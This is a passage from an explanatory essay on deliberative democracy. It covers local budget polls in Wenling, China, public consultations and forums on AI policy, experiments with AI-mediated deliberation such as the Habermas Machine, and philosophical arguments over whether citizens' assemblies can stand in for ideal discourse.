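|---|---|---|
| Inclusion of all affected | Random draw and 93% attendance, but two men for every woman | Migrants, about half the town's people, joined only in later years |
| Equal voice | Moderators trained to encourage equal discussion | Officials alone drew up the list of projects |
| Freedom from coercion | Private ratings, with officials watching the talks | The party restricts the press, the internet and advocacy groups |
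| Reasons rather than power | No general shift towards the views of the advantaged | Residents had no means of enforcing the officials' promise |
| Sincerity | No need to agree in public | People used to guarding their words may have done so here |
| Full information | Arguments on both sides and competing experts | Officials organized the committee that wrote the feasibility reports |
| Unlimited time | One day for 30 projects | No free public campaign beforehand |

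Attendance was much higher than in forums elsewhere, where few people accept the invitation, and this almost eliminated self-selection. But Frenkiel reports that people drawn by lot in Zeguo cannot opt out, although a few stayed away in 2005. Jurors cannot easily refuse either, so compulsory attendance does not by itself spoil a discussion. It matters more whether participants can speak freely.

As far as anyone can tell, residents could say what they liked about the roads, but they could not change the list. The poll corrected Jiang's mistake about sewage because he had put sewage works on the list. If he had left them off, residents could only have ranked roads and parks, and the officials would never have learned what the town wanted most. The figures on learning, polarization and the influence of the advantaged might still have been just as good. Elected governments choose the questions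 for their citizens' assemblies too, but their opponents can campaign publicly for a different question.

Discussion inside a forum can therefore be good even when the conditions around it are unfree. Within a few months, organizers can provide a random sample, patient moderators and a balanced booklet, but not the arguments that people outside would have developed if they had been free to. Suppose a government bans an anti-nuclear group and then holds an excellent forum on where to bury nuclear waste. The banned group's geologist may have been the only person who would have looked for a fault under the site. Coders could give every speech the top score because nobody in the room would know that anything was missing.

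The political system also affects what happens after the meeting. If officials ignore the result, participants need a newspaper, court or opposition party that is free to take up their complaint. In Zeguo, they depended on Jiang to keep his word. His good faith made the 2005 poll more effective than most citizens' assemblies, but a less willing successor could have ended the practice.

The ratings were still a better guide to which of the 30 projects residents wanted than the officials' guesses had been, though they were not evidence that residents accepted the party's right to choose those 30.

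### What became of the forums

Zeguo followed the strict rules of a deliberative poll only until 2009, according to Frenkiel. Later the organizers drew 100 of the 300 participants from a separate pool of village officials, entrepreneurs, lawyers, head teachers and other local elites. They also invited participants back for a second year because they thought experience made them more competent. The practice became more inclusive in other ways. Migrant workers got their own groups, and participants each visited at least ten families to collect opinions. From 2013 the township's congress passed rules to protect the meetings from unsympathetic leaders. But it has also rejected the participants' choices three times, so the results no longer bind it in practice.

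Xinhe, another township in the city of Wenling, had a different system that involved fewer ordinary people and spread further. There, mostly self-selected members of the local elite examine the whole budget with congress deputies. In the first year, they cut the money for replacing official vehicles from 700,000 to 500,000 yuan and gave the difference to the water supply. Frenkiel explains that other townships copied Xinhe because Zeguo's method was more radical, complex and expensive. Chen Yimin, the official who promoted both, considered Xinhe's volunteers more rational but conceded that Zeguo's participants were more representative.

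National leaders endorsed consultation while they tightened political control. In directives in 2013 and 2015, the party called for "socialist consultative democracy" to gather the people's wisdom, preserve social harmony and strengthen the legitimacy of its leadership. Under Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, it also forbade discussion of constitutional or liberal democracy. Baogang He and Mark Warren nevertheless found that local forums had begun to discuss more serious subjects, including compensation for land and demolished homes. In the city of Haining, people petitioning against the authorities could choose a citizens' jury from a pool of 100 to consider their case.

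Officials now describe Wenling's meetings as part of "whole-process people's democracy", Xi's term for a system in which citizens take part in public affairs through party-led channels. *听民声 解民忧 聚民智* ("Hear the people's voice, ease their worries, pool their wisdom"; Shen, Dai and Zhao 2025), an article in Chinese state media, reports that Wenling has held more than 30,000 meetings since 1999, with over 500,000 participants. In 2025, 77 city departments and local governments consulted residents about their budgets. One resident, chosen by lot, suggested that the tourism department spend another 100,000 yuan on promoting a geological park, and the department agreed. The article includes only success stories. It describes Xinhe's reform but doesn't mention Zeguo.

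National consultation involves much less discussion. In December 2025 the central government invited comments online for its 2026 work report. People could send suggestions on ten topics, such as trade, finance and travel in China, for officials to forward to the drafters, according to China Daily's *Inviting public opinions for 2026 China's Government Work Report* (2025). People who contribute this way don't hear each other's reasons or learn why the drafters reject a suggestion.

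### A path to democracy or a stronger party?

Baogang He and Mark Warren describe two possible futures. In one, deliberation gradually makes the regime more democratic. Consultation gives a decision legitimacy only if the people affected take part and believe they have influence, so officials have to include more of them. People who have been consulted come to expect it, and when discussion ends in disagreement, leaders can no longer claim a consensus and start to hold votes. In the other future, officials confine deliberation to local questions, solve enough problems to calm the public, and avoid wider change. They knew of no country that had become democratic in the first way, and by 2017 they thought that future the less likely one for China.

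The evidence since then mostly fits the second. *Policy capacity matters differently over time* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with officials and others involved in Wenling's participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. Political leaders' support was crucial in 2005 but later weakened. The practice survived an increasingly restrictive political climate because officials had developed the necessary skills, procedures and funding. This counts against the suspicion that it was only one ambitious secretary's project. But it survived as a routine of local administration and has not given residents any power over who governs them.

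*Consolidating authoritarianism with limited democratic governance* argues that the central government let Wenling's reform develop because it restrained local officials and so helped to stabilize authoritarian rule. This is consistent with a 2005 speech by Xi, then the provincial party secretary. Shen and colleagues quote him as saying that once elections, decisions, management and supervision in the villages were all democratic, the local party branch could easily play its full part as the leading core. Residents may also benefit. A party secretary who cannot spend the budget in secret is less able to waste it, and the sewers in Zeguo are useful to residents whether or not they helped the party.

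A field experiment in Chengdu, China, introduced participatory budgeting in randomly chosen communities to test how taking part affects citizens. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) reports that it increased civic activity unrelated to the budget and made people demand more improvement from the central government. It also made them more satisfied with national policies and the local economy. It did not significantly change how often they petitioned or spoke directly to officials.

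This result supports both sides of the dispute in part. The new demands are a first step that He and Warren's democratic route would require, while the party hopes for the greater satisfaction. Residents may have good reason to be more satisfied if the money went to things they needed. But people can want more from a government without wanting to replace it, and the experiment gives no sign that participants began to press for the power to replace theirs.

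## What have forums about AI, and discussions mediated by AI, shown?

The officials who sponsored the Zeguo poll also decided which projects residents could rank. A company that asks the public how its AI products should behave has similar power over the agenda and also decides what to do with the answers. The public consultations on AI since 2023 differ most in who chose the questions and whether participants talked to each other.

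### Three forums in the autumn of 2025

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to protect consumers from algorithms that make predictions about people, for instance when they apply for a job or a home. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on the law's proposals. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, and what the developers and users of such systems should be legally responsible for. A random sample of 52 can easily differ from statewide opinion by 14 percentage points, so the poll's results are much less precise for Colorado than for the country.

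Meanwhile, Government Technology reports, the legislature postponed enforcement of the law from February to the end of June 2026, and a state working group approved a new framework for revising the rules. More than 50 civil society organizations had also taken a position on the changes, so any influence the poll had would be hard to detect.

A month later the same lab held a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft helped organize it. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, it was an online deliberative poll of 503 people in the United States and India. Academics and non-profit organizations had checked the briefing materials for balance, and some also served as the experts.

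Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language.

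The guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that companies will release agents, much as the Danish briefing on environmental economics presupposed that the method would spread. Participants could object to particular uses, but anyone who thought the technology itself was premature had no obvious opportunity to say so.

The companies welcomed the results. Cohere's chief AI officer said they showed the importance of the company's existing priorities, and Meta called the forum a possible blueprint for further discussion. Neither company named a product it had changed or would change. Since the participants mostly asked for things the companies could easily agree to, the forum did not test how a sponsor would respond to unwelcome results. The lab has planned a 2026 forum with more companies.

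The Swiss assembly gave its members more control. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a research centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 (2.5%) volunteered. A weighted draw selected 40 members from the volunteers, which lowered the share with a university education from 49% to 38%. The organizers think some people didn't reply because they felt they knew too little about AI.

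The 40 members met for four days over two weekends in November 2025. They heard from experts and two members of parliament, then decided for themselves which issues mattered. Eight groups of issues became five, and the members drafted proposals on each and voted where they had to choose between versions. Their 20 final proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

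One proposal asks for long-term funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. The proposal serves EPFL's interests, and an EPFL professor had introduced the assembly to AI and spoken again at the expert hearings. But members may not have needed persuading, since 57% of questionnaire respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which shows that they felt no pressure, but not whether different speakers would have led them to different conclusions.

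Members reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, though there was no control group. They also wanted limits on AI systems' power to decide by themselves. EPFL and a foundation paid for the assembly. The organizers offer the proposals as a basis for political discussion, but no authority had promised to respond to them.

### Public input without discussion

The best-known early experiments with public input on AI involved little or no discussion. For Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* in 2023, about 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on other people's. Researchers merged the statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. Participants could add new ideas to the agenda, which few forums allow, but they could not ask each other what their statements meant. In the same year, OpenAI gave ten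 teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Some teams had people talk to each other, and others collected written views.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later and more direct attempt to change a company's rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time and disagreed mostly over political or sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

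OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant. It also acknowledges that people judged each answer in isolation. Someone might, for example, have ranked a sexually explicit answer highly without thinking about children who use the same product. In a discussion, another participant could have raised such concerns.

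| | Poll on Colorado's law | AI agents forum | Swiss assembly | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 202 Americans, 52 Coloradans | National samples, 503 people | Weighted lot, 40 of 177 volunteers | About 1,000 Americans | About 1,000 people who read English |
| Time | October 2025 | November 2025 | Four days in November 2025 | Online voting, 2023 | 5 to 20 prompts each |
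| Information | Briefing materials | Checked briefing, experts | Experts and politicians | Other people's statements | Sample answers |
| Who set the agenda | Organizers, from the law | Organizers, with companies | Members, within the subject of AI | Participants could add statements | OpenAI chose the prompts |
| Discussion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Decision rule | None, private answers | None, private answers | Agreement, with votes where needed | Votes, merged by researchers | Rankings, then company review |
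| Uptake | None known | Praise, no named change | None promised | A constitution for training a model | Some rules changed |

Of these consultations, OpenAI's had the clearest effect on a company's rules, but it involved no discussion. A company can use a ranking of four answers more easily than a forum's general wish for transparency, because the ranking applies to a specific sentence in a document. The ranking is also further from ideal deliberation, since nobody had to justify a preference to anyone who disagreed.

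Companies have continued to ask for people's views while making the decisions themselves. Anthropic has held conversations with people from religious and other traditions, which it hopes might inform the constitution of its model Claude. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment as one of the company's ways of gathering public feedback. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, objects that Claude's constitution places Anthropic above everyone else and is so thorough that it makes open questions look settled. It argues that legislatures and treaties should decide matters such as the use of AI to choose bombing targets.

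Others want the public to have a forum that no company controls. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a few executives and officials make the important decisions in private, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could ask whether to build a system at all. But because it would be independent, no one would be obliged to carry out its answer unless governments had agreed to do so beforehand.

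### A machine that drafts agreements

AI can also help run discussions on any subject. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the Habermas Machine, a system that writes a statement a small group can endorse (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The group's members never talk to each other but write privately to the machine, as the parties to a labour dispute might each talk to a mediator in a separate room.

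1. Each of about five people writes a short opinion on a question, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick the most promising drafts.
3. The group's members rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
4. Each member writes a criticism of the winning statement.
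5. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements, the members rank those, and each member finally chooses between the best original and the best revision.

A round takes about 15 minutes. If three people at the nuclear waste forum want to wait for the railway and two want to open the site now, the first statement might recommend waiting. The other two might object that it doesn't address the condition of the current storage, and the revised statement might then recommend waiting only if inspectors find that storage safe.

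To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The experiment is weak evidence of how the machine compares with a professional, because the human mediators were ordinary participants and could not revise their statements after criticism.

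Criticism improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version in 64% to 68% of choices. In a separate experiment, they also preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions written without them, so they were not just favoring whichever version came last.

The groups became less divided too. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's:

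group agreement = | % who agree − % who disagree |

A group split three to two scores 60 − 40 = 20, and one split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, so the score rises by 40 when one person in a three-to-two group joins the majority. The average rise was about eight points, equivalent to roughly one such change for every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 23% to 39%.

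In a comparison condition, 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change. But reading four short paragraphs is very different from having a conversation, so this doesn't show that machine mediation works better than letting people talk. Views converged about as much when groups preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the procedure of writing, drafting and endorsing may matter more than who does the drafting.

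Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a proportionate weight of 0.29. This rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. But opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation had chosen to resemble the British population. They considered nine questions over three one-hour sessions, without briefings or experts. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The shift on prisons matched the direction of the one in Manchester in 1994, but here the only new information came from a few other participants, through a machine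 that does not check facts.

People can also endorse a statement without accepting a norm. Participants reported no change in their own view in 60% of discussions, yet in 67% they said that the group's statement expressed their current view better than what they had first written. A skilful draft can achieve this by finding real common ground or by leaving out what people would have disagreed about. Tessler and colleagues note that someone may endorse a statement because it fairly records a disagreement. To meet Habermas's test, the two who wanted to open the site at once would have to accept waiting, not just the description of why others want to wait.

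### AI as a moderator or an assistant

Other systems assist people while they talk to each other. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial in which an AI assistant suggested ways to rephrase messages in a divisive online conversation. The writer could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed position on the policy. Under newer versions of the deliberative ideal, this gain in respect would be a success even without any movement towards agreement.

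Stanford's online platform uses software to run small-group discussions, which *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* presents mainly as a way to involve many more people. An older proposal, Deliberation Day, would have had the whole American public meet in small groups a few weeks before an election, and would probably have needed legislation and a large organization. With software, each group needs neither a hall nor a human moderator. But automated moderation did not make speaking time equal in "Shaping Our Future".

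### Sending an agent instead

A more radical idea is to have AI agents deliberate in people's place. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which each user has a lasting AI representative that starts from the user's views and deliberates when the user cannot. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system, where an agent interviews a person and then speaks for her in a discussion with other people's agents.

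The agents had to divide a budget among four priorities for AI policy, such as limits on government surveillance. Anthis and colleagues had first let agents draft policies in words, but the simulated people they represented were satisfied with almost anything, and every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity. With a fixed budget, one side's gain is another's loss. If p is the percentage a person wants for a priority and g the percentage the group settles on, then

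similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of |p − g| over the four priorities)

If a person wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 and gets 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 100 − 20 = 80.

In 5,947 discussions between AI agents representing simulated people, an agent moved the result further towards its person's wishes if it had instructions to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later in a round, or if they ran on Anthropic's Claude rather than on four other companies' models. Arguing analytically rather than through personal stories made no detectable difference. Longer messages may contain better reasons, but speaking order and the choice of model have nothing to do with the merits of a case.

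Anthis and colleagues then had 746 Americans try three procedures. On a ten-point scale, participants rated taking part themselves 7.6 on average, being represented by an AI agent 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone 6.1. The article reports that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, but this is based on one of three satisfaction measures, and the other two imply about 58% and 40%. Participants who took part directly talked with four AI agents, so nobody in the study deliberated with another person.

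People liked being represented more when their agents were less cooperative. This gives everyone a reason to choose an assertive agent, and anyone with a modest one loses influence. If everyone chooses an assertive agent, nobody gains an advantage and the discussion becomes less cooperative. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they have not tested this.

They also suggest that agents could discuss information that companies and governments keep confidential. This would move such a forum away from the ideal, and better agents could not fix the problem. If a person's agent accepts a rule for reasons she is not allowed to know, she cannot examine or dispute those reasons, so the agreement is the agent's rather than hers.

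### Deliberation without people

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could simulate a whole public without first interviewing the people they argue for. They used 640 imaginary Koreans, with realistic ages, jobs and life stories, and questions from two national surveys.

The simulated people's answers differed from those of the corresponding real group by 29 percentage points on average. They were also far too uniform. In the 110 cases where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulation got the direction right 49 times, no better than guessing.

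The agents' discussions looked much better than their opinions, because they gave reasons and answered each other. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides over three rounds. Jang and colleagues then repeated the discussions with each agent seeing only its own earlier speeches. In five of six language models, the groups reached nearly the same final positions, so most of the apparent persuasion did not depend on what other agents said. When agents restated their starting position in one line, far fewer of them changed sides.

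The problem did not show up in the quality scores. Discussions in which no agent changed its mind scored about as well for justification as discussions in which nearly half the agents did, and they scored better for respect.

The hardest test used South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built agents from the survey records of 498 real respondents, but the agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. The researchers conclude that simulated deliberation may be useful for finding arguments. A forum's organizers could run a simulation beforehand to look for objections missing from their briefing, without treating its result as the public's view.

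### What software improves and what it weakens

Software is good at giving everyone a turn. Each member of a Habermas Machine group submits an opinion and a criticism, so a quiet person cannot drop out as 11 people did at Europolis. Members write alone and don't see each other, which should reduce the pressure to conform and make it harder to discount someone's views because of her accent. None of the experiments above measured whether the software removes the differences by class or education that appear in spoken forums, and people who write well may still have an advantage.

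Enthusiasm for large-scale AI mediation exceeds the evidence for it. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five and suggest that newer models could process a thousand opinions at once. A model can summarize that many, but each person would still have time to read only a few. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the Habermas Machine, treats participation, equality and depth as goals that are hard to achieve together, and examines whether AI could ease the conflict between them. Having a thousand people each approve a summary would achieve broad participation without much depth of deliberation among them.

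Participants in discussions mediated by AI lose direct exchange with each other. In the nuclear waste example, the lorry driver could object to a sentence in the draft but could not ask the engineer how she knew that the containers would last. The machine would pass on his doubt in its own words, and he might never learn whether she had a good answer. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Habermas doubted that anyone could reliably imagine other people's positions, and a mediator that predicts everyone's reactions depends on doing so.

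Designers also gain influence that is hard to see. Unlike a human moderator's bias, a model's bias affects every group at once. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further when the machine's statements leaned towards one side, and found no clear link. But their check compared groups with each other, so it would tend to miss a slant common to all of them.

Who makes the mediating model matters most when the subject is AI. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine, and most of those who tested the budget agents work there too. In the budget experiments, Google's model Gemini wrote the final policy on AI safety spending. Nothing suggests that the policy favoured Google, but a public forum would not normally let a company it might regulate write up its conclusions. Organizers could give the same opinions to models from several companies and show participants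 where the drafts differ.

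## Can a real forum stand in for ideal discourse?

Suppose a citizens' assembly on the nuclear waste site votes 70 to 30 to wait for the railway, and the government announces that the matter is settled. A resident who wanted the site opened at once asks why the votes of a hundred strangers should settle it for her. The government could make either of two claims in reply. The evidential claim is that the vote is good evidence of what everybody, including her, would conclude in an ideal discourse. The authority claim is that the vote binds her because real citizens took part in it, whatever an ideal discourse would have concluded. Either claim can be true without the other, just as a thermometer gives good evidence without having any authority and a court's judgment can bind people even when it is mistaken.

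James Fishkin makes the best-known case for something close to the evidential claim. A random sample begins with roughly the same opinions as the public, so its opinions after a weekend of learning and discussion indicate what the public would think under good conditions. One of his examples is a deliberative poll held in Japan in 2011, when the government was considering replacing state pensions with individual investment accounts. Support for the accounts fell from 69% to 29%, and Fishkin thinks this was because participants realized that they would bear the investment risk themselves. He asks which of the two majorities a government should follow. A comparison with juries favors the later one, since nobody would convict a defendant on a vote the jury took before the trial.

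The comparison is a good reason to prefer the later opinion to the earlier one, but it does not show how close the later opinion is to the conclusion of an ideal discourse, since more discussion could still reverse the change.

Habermas is the main source of the authority claim, because he insists that people must actually hold the discourse. He adds that anyone who has to judge a norm alone takes on a heavier burden of justification (Habermas 1998). But his principle also leaves some room for the evidential claim. *Rethinking the Systemic Turn in Deliberative Democratic Theory* (Hejny and Andersen 2016) quotes it as saying that valid norms are those "that meet (or could meet) with the approval of all affected" in a discourse. If it is enough that people could approve, a forum might supply evidence of whether they could. Hejny and Andersen also find that Habermas does not fully explain whether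 the opinion of a whole society is just the sum of many good conversations between particular people or something more.

Habermas (2020), in *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts*, is more definite about mini-publics. He accepts that their members reach better-informed views than the public and can guide it, but he denies that a sample can replace the decision of the whole electorate. His reason is that norms differ from facts. If an engineer establishes how fast a steel container corrodes, the result is true even for people who have never heard of it. A norm demands something of people and binds them only if they can see it as deserving their recognition. Justifying a norm therefore ends in a conviction, shared by everyone involved, that it is equally in each person's interest, and a hundred assembly members cannot hold that conviction for millions of other people.

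On this argument, a forum lacks the authority of ideal discourse if almost none of the people affected took part. It may still have authority from another source, such as a parliamentary mandate, but then it has the same claim on the resident as any other public body.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose book Habermas was discussing, disagrees with him about whether agreement in discourse makes a norm right. According to Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Habermas thinks it does, whereas she thinks agreement only indicates that the norm is right. If she is correct, even people in an ideal discourse could agree on a norm that is wrong. A real forum would then give evidence about what they would agree on, and their agreement would itself be only evidence of what is right.

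### Would more forums give a better answer?

If one forum is weak evidence, a government might hold many and take the average. Whether this works depends on why forums go wrong. With made-up numbers, suppose that an ideal discourse would end with support for the waste site at 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that

forum's result = 0.70 + shared bias + the forum's own error

Every briefing booklet omits the same geological fault, which gives all the forums a shared bias of 0.08. Each forum also has its own error, from things like an unusually persuasive member, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging n forums divides that standard deviation by √n but leaves the shared bias unchanged. With 25 forums, the standard deviation falls to 0.10/5 = 0.02, but the average is still about 0.78.

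| Number of forums | Where the average falls 95% of the time | Typical distance from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 to 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.08 |

With 25 forums, the government has a narrower range than with one and would be more confident, but the range no longer includes the right answer.

Organizers can use the spread of results to estimate the forums' separate errors, but not the bias they share. To find a shared bias, they have to vary whatever they suspect of causing it, for example by giving half of the forums a booklet by a different author. If one half then averaged 0.78 and the other 0.71, the booklet would clearly matter, though the organizers would still have to work out which version was better. This method does not help with a bias that nobody suspects. Some causes are also hard to vary, such as the fact that nearly all forums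 consist of people who accepted an invitation.

### Do separate groups agree about justice?

Agreement between separate groups would still be some evidence that they are close to the ideal answer, since groups that reach incompatible answers cannot all be close to it. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested for such agreement in experiments on distributive justice, using a procedure that Karpowitz and colleagues later adapted to study gender and voting rules. The experiments draw on John Rawls's idea that fair principles are those people would choose if they did not know what place in society they would occupy. Rawls expected people in that position to make the lowest income as high as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximize the average income.

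Frohlich, Oppenheimer and their colleagues ran 98 experiments with groups of five students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. The students read about four principles and had to pass a test on them. Each group then spent about 25 minutes on average discussing which principle was fairest, and could add principles of its own. To adopt one, most groups had to agree unanimously by secret ballot. In the basic version, each student then drew an income class at random and received a small payment to match. In another version, the students knew they would earn their money at a task, but not what the task was. In both versions, the students could not tell which principle would pay them the most.

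Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The seven that failed were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly asked groups to vote after five minutes and stopped at the first deadlock. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle across all the experiments, only one chose Rawls's and ten chose Harsanyi's. About three-quarters chose to maximize the average income above a guaranteed minimum. This was the favourite at all four universities, even in Poland, which was then under communist rule. Students wanted to keep anyone from starving while still giving people a reason to work.

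This is impressive agreement on the type of rule. There was much less agreement on how high the minimum should be.

| University | Average guaranteed minimum (yearly income) | Standard deviation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Manitoba | $10,269 | $2,962 |
| Maryland | $10,983 | $3,901 |
| Florida State | $11,272 | $2,608 |
| Warsaw | $19,733 | $4,413 |

A government cannot guarantee a minimum income without setting an amount, and the Warsaw groups' amount was nearly twice that of the other groups. Mock juries had similar difficulty with dollar amounts when setting punitive damages.

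Discussion may also explain only part of the agreement. In the later gender experiment, 58% of participants had already preferred the principle their group later chose. If most people favour a safety net before they meet, separate groups will tend to choose one even if nobody says anything persuasive.

All the groups could also share a bias. They were students who had read similar descriptions of the same four principles, and a guaranteed minimum looks like a sensible compromise between the other options on that list. The researchers tried to guard against some such effects by raising the stakes in some sessions and removing every mention of justice in others. A more general bias would be harder to remove. Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, found evidence that several biases known from risky decisions also affect judgments about how to share resources fairly. These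 are the biases behind prospect theory, according to which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give too much weight to certainty. A guaranteed minimum could appeal to people partly because it is guaranteed. If so, students in Manitoba and Warsaw would agree because they share the same psychology, and their agreement would not show that the principle is fair.

The experiments also come closer to Rawls's test than to Habermas's. The students did not know their own economic interests, so nobody had to justify a rule to someone who knew she would lose from it. In Habermas's discourse, people know what they stand to lose, and they answer each other. The groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs, whose members knew their own circumstances, moved further apart.

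### Can a better forum give a worse answer?

A forum that meets more of the ideal conditions may not produce a result closer to the ideal. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described a similar problem in markets in their 1956 "theory of the second best". They showed that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting all the others is not necessarily best. For example, breaking up a polluting monopoly makes the market more competitive, but may also increase production and pollution.

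Suppose again that ideal discourse would put support for the waste site at 0.70. The assembly's volunteers trust the government more than most people do, which raises support by 0.10. The moderators also let residents of the valley talk far longer than anyone else, which lowers it by 0.08, so the result is 0.72. The organizers then train the moderators to divide speaking time equally. The forum meets one more condition of the ideal, but its result moves from 0.72 to 0.80, which is further from the ideal result.

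The philosopher David Estlund also argues against the view that real politics should mirror ideal deliberation. If powerful people dominate public debate, a noisy protest may bring the outcome closer to what fair discussion would have produced, even though shouting has no place in fair discussion. Forums face similar conflicts on a smaller scale. For example, requiring a unanimous decision can help outnumbered women speak, but it can also pressure dissenters to give in.

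This objection defeats the argument that a forum must be near the right answer because it meets six of the seven conditions. It does not show that improving a forum usually makes the answer worse. Two errors cancel out only if they push in opposite directions, and organizers who knew that the volunteers were too trusting would do better to recruit some sceptics than to rely on unequal speaking time to correct for it. There are also reasons to give people an equal say besides its effect on the result. But anyone who makes the evidential claim has to estimate which way each remaining defect pushes the result, rather than just count the defects.

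### Why should anyone else defer?

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) argues that mini-publics should not have the power to make binding decisions. Their supporters like them because deliberation filters out ill-considered opinions and random selection makes the group mirror the population. Lafont thinks that neither reason justifies giving them this power, and that each undermines the other.

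If a forum's value comes from filtering opinion through deliberation, there is no special reason for its members to resemble the public. A panel on nuclear waste might reach better conclusions if it included foreign engineers and excluded people who own houses near the site, just as courts exclude biased jurors. And if unfiltered opinion deserves no weight, it is hard to explain why the public should vote in elections.

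If a forum is valued for mirroring the public, filtering its members' opinions through deliberation undermines that value, because the more the members learn, the less they resemble the people who stayed at home. Even a perfectly representative sample will usually split into a majority and a minority who have heard the same evidence. The resident who wants the site opened at once cannot tell which side she would have joined. Lafont compares her position with that of someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty and therefore cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite.

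The Japanese pension poll suggests a partial answer. Given the size of the fall, at least 40 of every 69 supporters, or 58%, must have stopped supporting the accounts. If the sample was representative, a supporter who stayed at home and knew nothing else about herself should have thought that attending would more likely than not have changed her mind. But she does know more about herself, and if she has savings and does not mind risk, she may have more in common with the supporters who were not persuaded. Organizers could make the evidence more useful to her by publishing how opinion changed among people with different values and circumstances, and the reasons they gave.

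The political theorist Robert Goodin replies that people often defer without deferring blindly. Passengers on a sinking ship obey the captain partly because they judge that somebody has to coordinate the escape. Goodin's political example is the deliberative poll before Australia's 1999 referendum. Many participants stopped supporting the direct election of a president when they realized that only the political parties could run a nationwide campaign, so the winner would probably be a party politician. A television viewer who learned this could reasonably change her view too.

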